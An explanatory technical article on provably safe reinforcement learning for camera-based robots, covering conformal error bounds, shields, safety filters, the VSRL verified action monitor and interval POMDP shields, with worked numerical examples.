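# Provably safe reinforcement learning from camera images: constraining a policy with certified perception error

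## Why safety proofs are hard when the agent sees only images

In provably safe reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act, while a mathematical proof rules out a specified kind of accident or caps its probability. It is suited to uses where even one failure is unacceptable, such as self-driving cars and robots that work beside people. Most of the proofs assume that the positions of the system and the obstacles are known. A machine that steers by camera has to estimate its position from pixels with a neural network. The network makes mistakes, so a proof that treats the estimated position as the real one no longer applies. Nobody knows how to eliminate these mistakes, so researchers try to prove how large or how frequent they can be, and restrict the learned behaviour accordingly.

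### A robot, a camera and a wall

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and an observation of its current state. Over many attempts, or episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible on average. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. To learn, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it has not yet experienced.

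A robot drives down a corridor towards a wall at 1 m/s. Ten times a second it chooses either to drive on or to brake, and it earns reward for every metre it covers. The state is its distance d from the wall and its speed. The safety constraint is that it never reaches the wall while still moving. If braking slows it by 2 m/s every second, the robot needs 0.25 m to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). At full speed, a collision is therefore already unavoidable at any distance below 0.25 m. Driving on for another tenth of a second covers 0.10 m, so driving on is safe at 0.35 m or more, and below that the robot must brake.

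This rule is a small safety proof, and larger ones have the same structure. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 only if every state the action can lead to is safe and offers at least one action that also passes the check. By induction, a system that starts in a safe state with at least one verified action, and takes only verified actions, stays safe until the episode ends. The check can reject a harmless action, which is called conservatism, but it never passes a harmful one.

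Now suppose the robot estimates d from a camera image. The network's estimate is 0.45 m, but the true distance is 0.30 m. The rule allows the robot to keep driving, and a tenth of a second later it is 0.20 m from the wall at full speed. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. The induction is valid, but it assumes the rule is applied to the true d, and the robot applied it to an estimate.

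The repair is easy to state. If someone can prove that the estimate is never off by more than ε, the robot may drive on only when the estimate minus ε is at least 0.35 m. With ε = 0.15 m, the threshold on the estimate rises to 0.50 m, and the induction holds again with one added premise. This margin can make the robot brake too early, by 0.15 m when the estimate is exact and by 0.30 m when the estimate is 0.15 m too short.

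Surveys of the field acknowledge that they assume the agent can observe the full state, an assumption that fails when it sees only camera images. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the state is fully observable with bounded precision and leave partial observability aside. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume in their examples that the agent and its safeguard both know the precise state, and concede that this may be unrealistic. Their safeguard ensures that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but they note that it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

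One way to extend the proof to the camera is to model how each true state produces an image. A 240 by 320 pixel colour image holds 230,400 numbers, which depend on lighting, dirt, shadows and whatever else is in view. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) consider such a model infeasible in practice for an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera. They say that earlier methods of restricting the agent's actions either assumed perfect perception or needed such a model.

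Some of the difficulty would remain even with a flawless network. A plain white wall that fills the frame can look the same from 0.3 m as from 1 m, and a single still image shows little about speed. A rule based only on that image must treat both distances alike, so if driving on is unsafe at one of them, a safe rule forbids it at both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) makes this measurable as the number of harmless actions a safeguard must refuse because of how a network has encoded the image.

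### Confidence scores and certified bounds

Most image classifiers end in a softmax layer, which converts the raw outputs into positive scores that add up to one. Nothing in the training makes these scores probabilities, though people tend to read them that way. A network that gives "path clear" a score of 0.97 may be wrong on 3% of such images, or on 30%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calls the softmax score a heuristic notion of uncertainty and warns that it may be arbitrarily overfit.

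Certified uncertainty, by contrast, is an error bound backed by a theorem with stated assumptions. Those assumptions may fail in practice, but we can sometimes test them, whereas a bare confidence score of 0.97 comes with no stated assumptions to test. Work on camera-based agents uses three kinds of bound.

A worst-case bound holds for every image in some described set. Verification tools have typically defined that set by letting each pixel vary by a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that this misses the structure of many real disturbances. A slight camera tilt, for example, moves many pixels together. They construct a mapping from states to images whose outputs they can bound under such geometric changes. Tools designed for known states can then compute an outer bound on the states the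 system might reach.

Conformal bounds are statistical. They come from held-out labelled images and hold for a chosen fraction of new images, such as 90%. Computing them doesn't require a model of the camera or the network.

Confidence intervals on error rates bound how often the perception model gives each wrong answer. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use a finite set of true states and a finite set of network outputs, and estimate the probability of each output given each true state. Because the data are finite, they keep an interval for each probability. For example, if the network misreads none of 100 independent images from a particular position, its error rate there could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is δ, the chance that the calibration data produce an interval that excludes the true error rate.

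Krasowski and colleagues' survey reserves the term "provably safe" for hard guarantees and puts probabilistic ones in a separate class, so only worst-case bounds qualify. With real photographs, probabilistic guarantees are often the only ones available, because a worst-case bound requires a description of every image the camera might deliver.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used conformal method, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data in two. One part trains the perception model and the other calibrates it.

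1. Train the network on one set of images and then leave it alone.
2. Take 99 fresh images, each with the true distance from a laser rangefinder.
3. For each of them compute the error, the absolute difference between the network's estimate and the laser's reading.
4. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of calibration images, α is the allowed miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 this is 0.9 × 100, the 90th smallest error. That error is the margin ε.
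5. For a new image, report the interval from the estimate minus ε to the estimate plus ε.

The interval contains the true distance with probability at least 90%. If the new image is of the same kind as the others, its unknown error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when grouped with the 99 known errors (leaving ties aside). The error stays within the margin exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90 times in 100. This argument holds regardless of the network's quality, but a bad network produces large errors in step 3, so it gets a wide margin and a useless but valid interval.

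The formula also determines how much data a strict guarantee requires. At α = 0.01, the same 99 images are just enough, since k is 99 and the margin equals the largest error. At α = 0.001, the guarantee requires at least 999 images; with fewer, k exceeds n and the margin is infinite. A very small miss rate therefore requires many labelled images and often a wider margin. But a 90% margin gives a moving robot little protection. A robot that takes ten images a second takes 600 in a minute, so at a miss rate of 10% it should expect about 60 misses, though a miss does harm only if it happens near the wall and the error is in the wrong direction.

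Designers can choose what counts as an error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls this choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. Only overestimates endanger the wall robot, so designers could score each image by the estimated distance minus the true distance. The 90th smallest score is never larger than the two-sided margin, and it still guards against overestimates at the same rate.

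For a classifier, the method gives a set of labels instead of an interval. Suppose the network sorts images into "near", "middle" and "far", and the score is one minus the softmax value of the correct label. This score is heuristic, and the calibration data set the cutoff. If the 90th smallest score on the calibration images is 0.8, the predicted set for a new image contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.2. An image with 0.70 for "far", 0.25 for "middle" and 0.05 for "near" gets the set "far or middle".

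### The assumption behind the count

The counting argument holds only if the new error is equally likely to take any rank. This condition is called exchangeability. A sequence of data points is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

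Driving robots easily violate exchangeability. If a team calibrates at noon and drives at dusk, the new errors tend to be larger than most of the calibration errors. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from one run are nearly identical, so they provide far less evidence than 99 separate trials. Scarbro and Mangal point out that changing the policy can also violate exchangeability, even if the surroundings, camera and network stay the same, because the robot then reaches states that were rare in the calibration data.

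### Coverage is an average

Coverage, the share of cases in which the predicted set contains the truth, is an average over all the camera's images. Suppose that 10% of the images are taken at night, and that the margin is large enough for every daytime image but for only half of the night images. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The robot therefore meets a 95% target even though its distance bound fails on half of the night images. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which a method has 90% coverage because it always covers one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and never covers the other.

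Perception errors on difficult images matter more for safety than they do in, say, a photo archive, because those images may well coincide with dangerous moments. Glare off a glass door and a wall that fills the frame are both difficult for a network, and both occur just in front of something solid.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, with its own sorted list of errors and its own margin. The guarantee then holds within every group, provided the groups are few and known in advance, but each margin is based on far fewer images. If ten of the 99 calibration images are night images and α = 0.1, the night margin is the 10th smallest of ten errors, which is the largest. At α = 0.05, the formula requires the 11th smallest of ten errors, which doesn't exist, so the night margin becomes infinite and the robot is not allowed to move at night.

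Another remedy makes the margin depend on the image by dividing each error by the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. Intervals then widen where that estimate is high, but the theorem still guarantees coverage only on average. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *VISION-SLS*, a method for steering from camera images with error bounds that vary with the state. They tested it on a simulated car and quadrotor and on a real ground vehicle. Their guarantee that the vehicle respects its constraints holds only if those bounds are valid, and they calibrated the bounds empirically.

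A useful coverage guarantee for each individual image requires further assumptions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that achieves 1 − α coverage for every individual input, whatever the data distribution, must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α. Roughly, for any image and any distance, there could be a world in which that image is extremely rare and always appears at that distance. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same in that world as in the ordinary one, so a method that is valid in both must include that distance in its interval for that image. Because this is true of any distance, the interval must include every distance. An engineer who wants more than average coverage has to add knowledge from outside the data, such as a list of groups or a limit on how fast the error can change from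 one state to the next.

The 90% is also an average over random draws of the calibration images. Any particular set of 99 images gives a margin whose true coverage is somewhat above or below 90%. In the standard case without ties, the variance of that coverage is at most about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 images and 1 point for 1,000. When the margin is the 90th smallest of 99 errors, a little under half of all calibration sets yield coverage below 90%. A binomial calculation shows that a designer who wants the probability of this to be at most δ = 0.05 must use the 95th smallest error instead. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution, because exchangeability alone is not enough.

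### How a bound reaches the action

An error bound improves safety only when some component of the system uses it. That component can block the agent's actions, correct them, or lower the reward the agent receives for them.

A shield lists the permitted actions in each situation and blocks the rest. When an action's outcome is partly random, Koenighofer and colleagues permit it if the agent can then act so that its probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most a threshold λ. They tried several thresholds on a simulated drone that delivers a parcel among buildings, with a horizon of 20 steps and a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes the drone off course. At λ = 0, the drone learned to fly the long way round a building. At λ = 0.03 and 0.05, the shield allowed it to fly through the gap between the buildings. Drones trained under these two shields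 learned faster and earned more reward than drones trained with no shield or with the λ = 0 shield.

All of these shields received the drone's exact cell. A shield computed as if the agent knew the true state is called a perfect-perception shield, and it can also serve as a starting point for agents that rely on cameras. Scarbro and colleagues build one first, then use conformal sets to decide which of the actions it permits should still be allowed when the state is uncertain.

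A safety filter replaces or minimally changes a proposed action when that action threatens safety. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the filter into a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that tests each proposed action, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback at the last safe moment, and others solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the proposed one. Suppose the wall robot is moving slowly, the certified distance (the estimate minus ε) is 0.20 m, and the policy proposes 1 m/s. A shield would remove that command from the allowed actions, whereas a filter could lower it to 0.7 m/s, which still leaves room for one more step and a full stop. The two terms overlap in the literature, and Koenighofer and colleagues also use "shield" for a component that overwrites an unsafe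 action after the agent has chosen it.

When a safety filter corrects a policy that learned from images, it can push the robot into situations that the policy's training demonstrations never contained. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this problem in vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The filter also depends on its inputs, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends monitoring these while the robot runs, including how fresh the sensor readings are and how uncertain the state estimate is.

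The mildest way to use a bound is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent enters a region that the certified estimate marks as possibly dangerous, so that the agent learns to keep away. This needs no component between the policy and the motors and no model of how the robot moves, but it does not guarantee that any single action is safe. Krasowski and colleagues give two reasons. A hand-written reward can omit a detail that the agent then exploits, and even with a correct reward, a trained policy can fail in situations unlike those it trained on. In another of Koenighofer and colleagues' simulations, a delivery drone has to avoid a second drone. An agent with only a collision penalty eventually learned to do this, but after many violations. The shielded agent had no violations and learned in a fraction of the time, but its shield had access to the exact positions of both drones.

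## An object detector feeding a formally verified action monitor

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, built a learning system around the repair that worked for the wall robot, which was to subtract ε from the measured distance and then apply a braking rule that comes with a proof. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, they named the system Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL) and presented it as a first approach to formal safety constraints on end-to-end visual policies, which are networks that turn a raw image directly into an action. Unlike earlier methods with formal constraints, VSRL took object positions from the image instead of from the simulator's internal state.

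### Two networks, one image

In VSRL, every camera image goes to two networks. The policy uses the whole image to propose an action, while an object detector returns only the coordinates of the objects that matter for safety, such as the robot and the hazards. A monitor then uses those coordinates to classify the proposed action as safe or unsafe. VSRL executes a safe action and replaces an unsafe one with an action chosen uniformly at random from those the monitor accepts.

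VSRL uses two networks because much of what earns reward has nothing to do with safety. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird collects seed while avoiding a car and a coyote. The policy has to see the seed to score well, but a safety check needs only the bird, the car and the coyote. Their earlier system, FOSSIL, located these objects by comparing stored pictures of them with parts of the frame. VSRL replaced this template matching with a trained network.

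The detector uses the CenterNet design. For each kind of object and each cell of a grid laid over the image, it estimates the probability that the object's centre lies there. The grid is four times coarser than the image, so two further outputs correct the rounding. A detection counts if its probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring cell has a higher one. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector before the agent took its first action, using only one picture of each object and one of the background. A program pasted the objects onto the background at random positions, with flips and rotations, to produce 20,000 new images for each round of training. These positions served as the labels.

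### What the theorem prover checks

The monitor comes from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which software makes decisions at separate moments and physics runs continuously in between. The statement to prove has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here "init" describes the permitted starting states, "ctrl" lists the choices open to the controller, and "plant" is a set of differential equations for the motion that follows. The star means that choice and motion may repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the system starts in a permitted state and the controller only makes choices from the list, the system is safe at all times.

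The usual proof generalises the wall robot's induction. It needs an invariant, a condition that holds in every starting state, implies safety and still holds after each round of choice and motion. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks each step of the proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the procedure as reducing each formula to simpler ones until those that remain can be proved. Once the proof is complete, the condition under which "ctrl" permits an action becomes the monitor, which is a single arithmetic check on the current values at run time.

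Hunt and colleagues introduce the method with a point that moves along a line and must not hit a fixed obstacle. Let d be the measured distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the proposed acceleration, B the strongest available braking and T the longest time between two decisions. The monitor accepts a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

The formula describes a worst case in which the robot accelerates at a for the whole interval T and then brakes as hard as it can. It travels vT + aT²/2 while accelerating, reaches speed v + aT, and needs another (v + aT)²/(2B) to stop. The sum of these distances must fit within d − ε. Multiplying through by 2B gives the condition above.

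For example, a robot drives at 4 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s², decides every 0.1 s and proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Before its next decision it would cover 0.41 m and reach 4.2 m/s, and it would then need 2.205 m to stop. So d − ε must exceed 2.615 m. At a measured distance of 3 m and with ε = 0.3 m, 2.7 m remain and the monitor allows the action. With ε = 0.5 m, only 2.5 m remain and the monitor blocks it. The robot may still hold its speed, which requires 2.4 m, or accelerate at up to about 0.94 m/s², so the less accurate detector limits its acceleration but doesn't force it to brake.

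The ε in this formula bounds the error in the distance. The detector locates both the robot and the obstacle, and the two errors can add up, so a distance bound of 0.3 m requires each position to be accurate to within 0.15 m.

The example is a teaching version, and its printed coordinates make the point drive away from the obstacle. This is evidently a mistake, and the condition above is the intended one. Apart from ε, that condition matches the one Fulton and colleagues give for a car approaching a stop sign. It also assumes that the robot is still moving when the interval T ends. If gentle braking stops the robot earlier, the standard formula gives a distance that is slightly too short, so *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a separate formula for that case. For their moving robots and cars, Hunt and colleagues used models that others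 had already verified.

### Four assumptions and two theorems

VSRL's guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within ε of its true position.
2. The starting states are safe, and every state that the agent reaches through safe actions offers at least one more safe action.
3. The equations of motion are correct wherever safety is at stake, in the sense that they allow for everything that can actually happen.
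4. The abstract description of the controller is correct in the same sense.

The first theorem is about safe exploration. If the assumptions hold and every action goes through the monitor, every state the agent reaches is safe. This holds during training as well as use, however bad the initial policy is.

The second theorem, in the 2020 version, is about reward. A learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in the original environment will converge to the best safe policy when combined with the monitor. To prove this, Hunt and colleagues treat the monitor as part of a second environment, in which an unsafe action has the same average effect and reward as a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 0.6, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.1, and the monitor rejects acceleration. The 0.6 splits evenly between the other two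 actions, so the robot holds its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. Every policy in the second environment therefore corresponds to a safe policy in the original one with the same expected reward. Safe policies behave the same in both environments, so the best policy in the second gives the best safe policy in the original.

A more obvious design would delete the unsafe actions from the policy's own distribution and rescale the rest, giving 0.75 and 0.25 in the example. Hunt and colleagues avoided this because the agent would then learn from actions drawn from a distribution it had not learned, which may interfere with training. They preferred a random replacement to a fixed one because the agent would have no reason to stop proposing a rejected action that always led to the same safe action. Random replacements make the outcome more variable, which they expected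 the agent to learn to avoid.

In the conference version of *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) kept the correspondence between policies but dropped the claim of convergence. The theorem states only that an optimal policy in the second environment is optimal among the safe policies in the first. An algorithm that converges in one environment may not converge in another, so they say that existing convergence results carry over only if they do not rely on specific properties of the original environment.

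"Safe" in this theorem means "accepted by the monitor". A policy that accelerates at 3 m in the braking example counts as unsafe when ε = 0.5 m, even if the detector is exact and there is plenty of room. The theorem therefore does not show how much reward is lost to conservatism. With a very large ε, the best policy that the monitor accepts might hardly move.

### The bound that nobody certified

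In 2020, Hunt and colleagues called all four assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. A year later they called the first one strong, because no method existed for verifying that an object detector's errors stay within ε, and because there was no compelling evidence that bounded position errors cover all the ways detectors fail. The designer therefore has to supply ε. The theorem prover checks what follows from it, but neither the prover nor the experiments establish that the detector's errors stay within it.

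The assumption can fail badly when the detector misses an object. The detector discards every candidate with a probability below 0.5. If it assigns a real hazard a probability of 0.4, the monitor receives no coordinates for that hazard and can't check the action against it. Raising ε doesn't help, because there is no measured position to subtract it from.

A bound is easier to obtain for more conventional sensors. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* suggests taking it from the sensor's specification, such as the stated error of a GPS receiver, or from experimental measurements. It adds that with a probabilistic bound, the guarantee becomes a probability of safety. Conformal prediction could supply a probabilistic bound for an object detector, but Hunt and colleagues did not try this.

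Even a correct ε leaves a gap in the proof. The first theorem establishes safety for the positions that the detector reports. If "safe" means a reported distance greater than ε, and the report is off by at most ε, then the true distance is greater than zero and the real robot is safe at that moment. But the third assumption requires the reported positions to change from one image to the next in a way that the equations of motion allow. A detector whose error fluctuates within ε will break this assumption, because the reported position of a stationary obstacle will jump between images.

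Suppose ε is 0.5 m and the robot from the braking example is 2.7 m from the obstacle, but the detector reports 3.2 m. The monitor subtracts 0.5 m and gets 2.7 m, which exceeds the required 2.615 m, so it lets the robot accelerate at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the true distance is 2.29 m and the robot needs 2.205 m to stop, so braking immediately would still prevent a collision. The detector now correctly reports 2.29 m, but the monitor subtracts 0.5 m, gets 1.79 m and rejects every action, including full braking. This is a stuck state, in which VSRL has no permitted action to substitute. The example violates the second and third assumptions, although the first holds throughout.

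The fix is to permit full braking at all times, whatever the monitor returns. The 2016 ground-robot work does this. Its model keeps the true position and the measured position as separate variables, lets the measurement vary freely within the error bound at each step, and adds the bound to the stopping distance, so the proof covers the true position. VSRL's theorem is weaker on this point, which is a little surprising because VSRL draws on the same line of research and family of theorem provers.

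*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends this treatment of sensor error to monitors that check the model itself. The controller must choose actions that are safe for every true value within the measurement's error bound. While the system runs, the monitor also checks whether some true motion consistent with the model could have produced the measurements, and a fallback controller takes over if none could. Mitsch and Platzer found that comparing each measurement only with the previous one allows slow drift. After n steps, the true value can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2ε(n + 1), or 11 m for ε = 0.5 m and ten steps. A monitor that carries forward bounds from the whole history of measurements detects the drift earlier. They also assume that the sensor never exceeds its stated error, so the proof does not cover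 a hazard that a camera misses altogether.

VSRL does not check whether the system's actual motion matches the equations. It takes its action monitor from a method Fulton and Platzer published in 2018, which pairs that monitor with a second one that makes this comparison. Hunt and colleagues used only the action monitor, so if the road is slippery and the brakes deliver half of B, nothing in VSRL detects it.

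### Four simulated environments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. VSRL used PPO with the monitor added, so the comparison isolates the monitor's effect.

In the XO environment, the agent collects X symbols for a reward of 1 each and loses 1 for touching an O. In adaptive cruise control, a car follows another and must neither run into it nor fall too far behind. In goal finding, the agent must reach a green circle without touching any red ones, and a collision ends the episode. The fourth environment, pointmesses, is deliberately designed so that collisions can lead to more reward. The agent earns reward for cleaning up messes, and when it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes appear in its place. The published code, IBM's *vsrl framework*, includes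 a similar task in which a robot vacuum cleaner must not break vases.

The figures below come from the 2021 version and are medians over at least four runs. "Unsafe" is the total number of unsafe actions.

| Environment | PPO reward | PPO unsafe | VSRL reward | VSRL unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10 | 14,108 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
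| Pointmesses | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

Of the four rows, only XO differs between the two versions. In 2020, Hunt and colleagues reported a reward of 10.5 for both methods and 7,500 unsafe actions for PPO.

VSRL took no unsafe action in any of the four environments. It lost reward in only one, goal finding, where the difference of about 2% is small compared with the uncertainty in both results. The safety constraint reduced reward so little mainly because three of the four tasks already reward safe behavior. In cruise control, the best policy keeps a safe distance and is easy to learn. The monitor mostly removed actions that would have lowered the score, and VSRL did better than PPO from early in training. In XO, touching an O loses a point, and in goal finding, a collision ends any chance of reaching the goal.

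Pointmesses is the only environment in which breaking the safety rules was meant to increase reward. Both agents struggled with the task and ended with negative rewards, and PPO scored slightly worse than VSRL despite taking 3,819 unsafe actions. The result shows that the monitor stopped the agent from breaking the rules to gain reward. It is poor evidence of how much reward an agent gives up by staying safe, because the unrestricted agent never learned to gain reward by breaking the rules.

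With FOSSIL, Fulton and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for each action the monitor rejected. The penalty lowered overall performance and did not lead the agent to avoid unsafe states.

### Simple pictures and hand-copied constraints

The zeros in the table are better evidence about the monitor than about perception. The scenes consisted of a few objects of fixed size, such as coloured circles and crosses, on a known background, and the detector had trained on pictures of those same objects. Hunt and colleagues cited this visual simplicity as their reason for cutting the network down to its first block. In the three environments with continuous motion, they also assumed separate sensors for the agent's speed and heading, so the image had to supply only positions. In such scenes even a small detector can be accurate to within a small ε, which lets the monitor block few useful actions.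 Neither version of the paper reports a measured error for the detectors. The experiments therefore don't show how well the monitor would work with glare, partly hidden obstacles or an object that the detector had never seen.

IBM says that a good pre-trained detector would be essential for real scenes. Speed would probably not be an obstacle, since Hunt and colleagues cite 52 to 142 frames per second for CenterNet, and the monitor's computation grows linearly with the number of object types. As a next step, they suggest hardening the detector against deliberate attacks.

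The proof is harder to scale because each new environment needs its own model of the relevant motion and its own proof, and no algorithm can decide every such proof automatically. Choosing a random safe action is also easy only when the set of safe actions has a simple shape, as it did in all four environments. The last step, turning the proof into a program, is less formal. The code can run KeYmaera X and import its monitors directly, but IBM notes that someone often has to translate the proved constraints into Python by hand. A mistake in that translation would leave the robot unprotected even if the proof is correct.

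## A shield that reasons over the history of uncertain observations

Scarbro and colleagues' conformal shield, which combines a perfect-perception shield with conformal sets of possible states, uses only the current image. If a blurred frame leaves three positions plausible, the shield permits only actions that are safe at all three, even if the previous ten frames clearly indicated one of them. Scarbro and Mangal's interval POMDP shield carries information from one image to the next by tracking the probability of each possible state and updating it after every action and image. It also accounts for uncertainty in the network's error rates.

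### Belief updates

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the state. It adds a set of observations and, for each true state, the probability of each observation. For a camera-based agent, the observation is the perception model's output, such as "near". The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the possible true states, given its past actions and observations. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

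b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ N

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and Z(o | s′) is the probability that the perception model outputs o when the true state is s′. The sum is the predicted probability that the system is in s′ after the action, and multiplying by Z corrects this prediction using the new image. Dividing by N, the total of these products over all states s′, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

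Suppose the wall robot distinguishes only two states, "clear" and "close", and starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. It waits, so the state stays the same, and the network outputs "clear", as it does for 80% of images taken when the way is clear and 30% of those taken close to the wall. Multiplying each belief by the matching rate gives 0.40 and 0.15, so the belief in "clear" rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 0.73. A second "clear" raises it to 0.88.

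This calculation treats successive errors as independent given the true state. A robot that photographs the same glare on a glass door twice will probably make the same error both times, but the calculation counts the two observations as independent evidence.

### Error rates for each true state

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the designer knows the dynamics T, and they estimate Z by counting the perception model's outputs separately for each true state. These estimates still apply when the policy changes, because the policy affects where the robot goes but not how the network reads an image taken there. Suppose a network misreads 20% of images taken close to the wall and 1% of all others. The overall error rate is about 2% under a policy that keeps the robot close to the wall 5% of the time, and 10.5% under one that keeps it there half the time. An overall rate measured under the first policy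 is therefore far too low for the second, but the separate rates of 20% and 1% apply to both.

How well this works depends on how the states are defined. In practice a state is a bin, such as all distances between 0.3 m and 0.6 m. The error rate may be different for a policy that stays near 0.3 m than for one that stays near 0.6 m.

Deployment shift is a change in the images, such as from noon to dusk, and it makes the counts wrong for every policy. Scarbro and Mangal argue that their model at least places the uncertainty in each state's error rate, which is the quantity that deployment shift alters, whereas a conformal set does not bound that rate. This would help a designer who wanted to widen the intervals by hand, but intervals computed from noon images are not guaranteed to contain the dusk rates. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation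 of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this problem with interval models whose safety guarantee adapts to the conditions met in testing, including conditions unlike the original data. They evaluated the method on a synthetic perception model and on a simulated car climbing a hill.

### From counts to intervals

Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson interval to turn each count into a range of plausible rates. Suppose that k out of n images from one true state produce a certain output, and that the interval may miss the true rate with probability at most δ′. The lower end is the rate at which k or more such outputs would occur with probability δ′/2, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur with that same probability. With 5 such outputs in 100 images and δ′ = 0.05, the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

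For an output that never occurred, the lower end is zero and the upper end is

1 − (δ′/2)^(1/n)

With 100 images and δ′ = 0.05, this is 3.6%. (The limit of 3% given earlier for the same case spends the whole 5% on the upper end.)

The shield needs every interval to be correct at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. With 15 true states and 15 possible outputs there are 225 intervals, so splitting a total failure probability of δ = 0.05 equally gives each interval about 0.0002. The upper limit on the probability of an error never seen in 100 images then rises from 3.6% to 8.7%. For a state with only ten images the limit is 60%, which is a problem because dangerous states often have the fewest images.

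The union bound holds regardless of how the intervals depend on one another, but this makes the intervals wider than necessary. All the counts for one true state come from the same images, so they are closely linked. Scarbro and Mangal accept the extra width and reject the narrower Wilson interval because its actual coverage can fall below the stated level in small samples.

### A set of beliefs

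An interval POMDP gives a range for each observation probability, so a single history is consistent with many beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal illustrate this with a two-state example whose numbers also fit the waiting robot. Suppose the robot's belief in "clear" is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network outputs "clear" with probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the way is clear, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if the wall is close.

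The lowest new belief combines the least favourable values:

0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.54

The highest combines the most favourable ones:

0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31, or about 0.87

To decide on an action, the shield takes the least favourable belief in the set and adds up the probability of all the states where a perfect-perception shield would permit that action. It permits the action only if the total is at least β. If driving on is safe only in "clear" and β is 0.7, the robot may not drive yet, because the worst-case total is 0.54. A shield that used only the middle of each range would get 0.73 and permit driving. Unlike a shield that starts afresh with each image, the interval shield can accumulate evidence. A second "clear" raises the worst case to 0.67 and a third raises it to 0.78, so the interval shield then permits driving too.

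### Enclosing the set with linear programs

With more than two states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes unmanageable. Its corners come from combining each corner of the old set with each choice of interval endpoints. With 16 states, one output allows up to 65,536 such choices, and every further image can multiply the number of corners again. Dividing by N can also make the set non-convex, so a mixture of two possible beliefs may itself be impossible.

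Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a simpler set, which they call the envelope, that is certain to contain the exact one. The envelope is bounded by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. They find each limit with a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Standard solvers handle linear programs quickly, but two features of the belief update are not linear.

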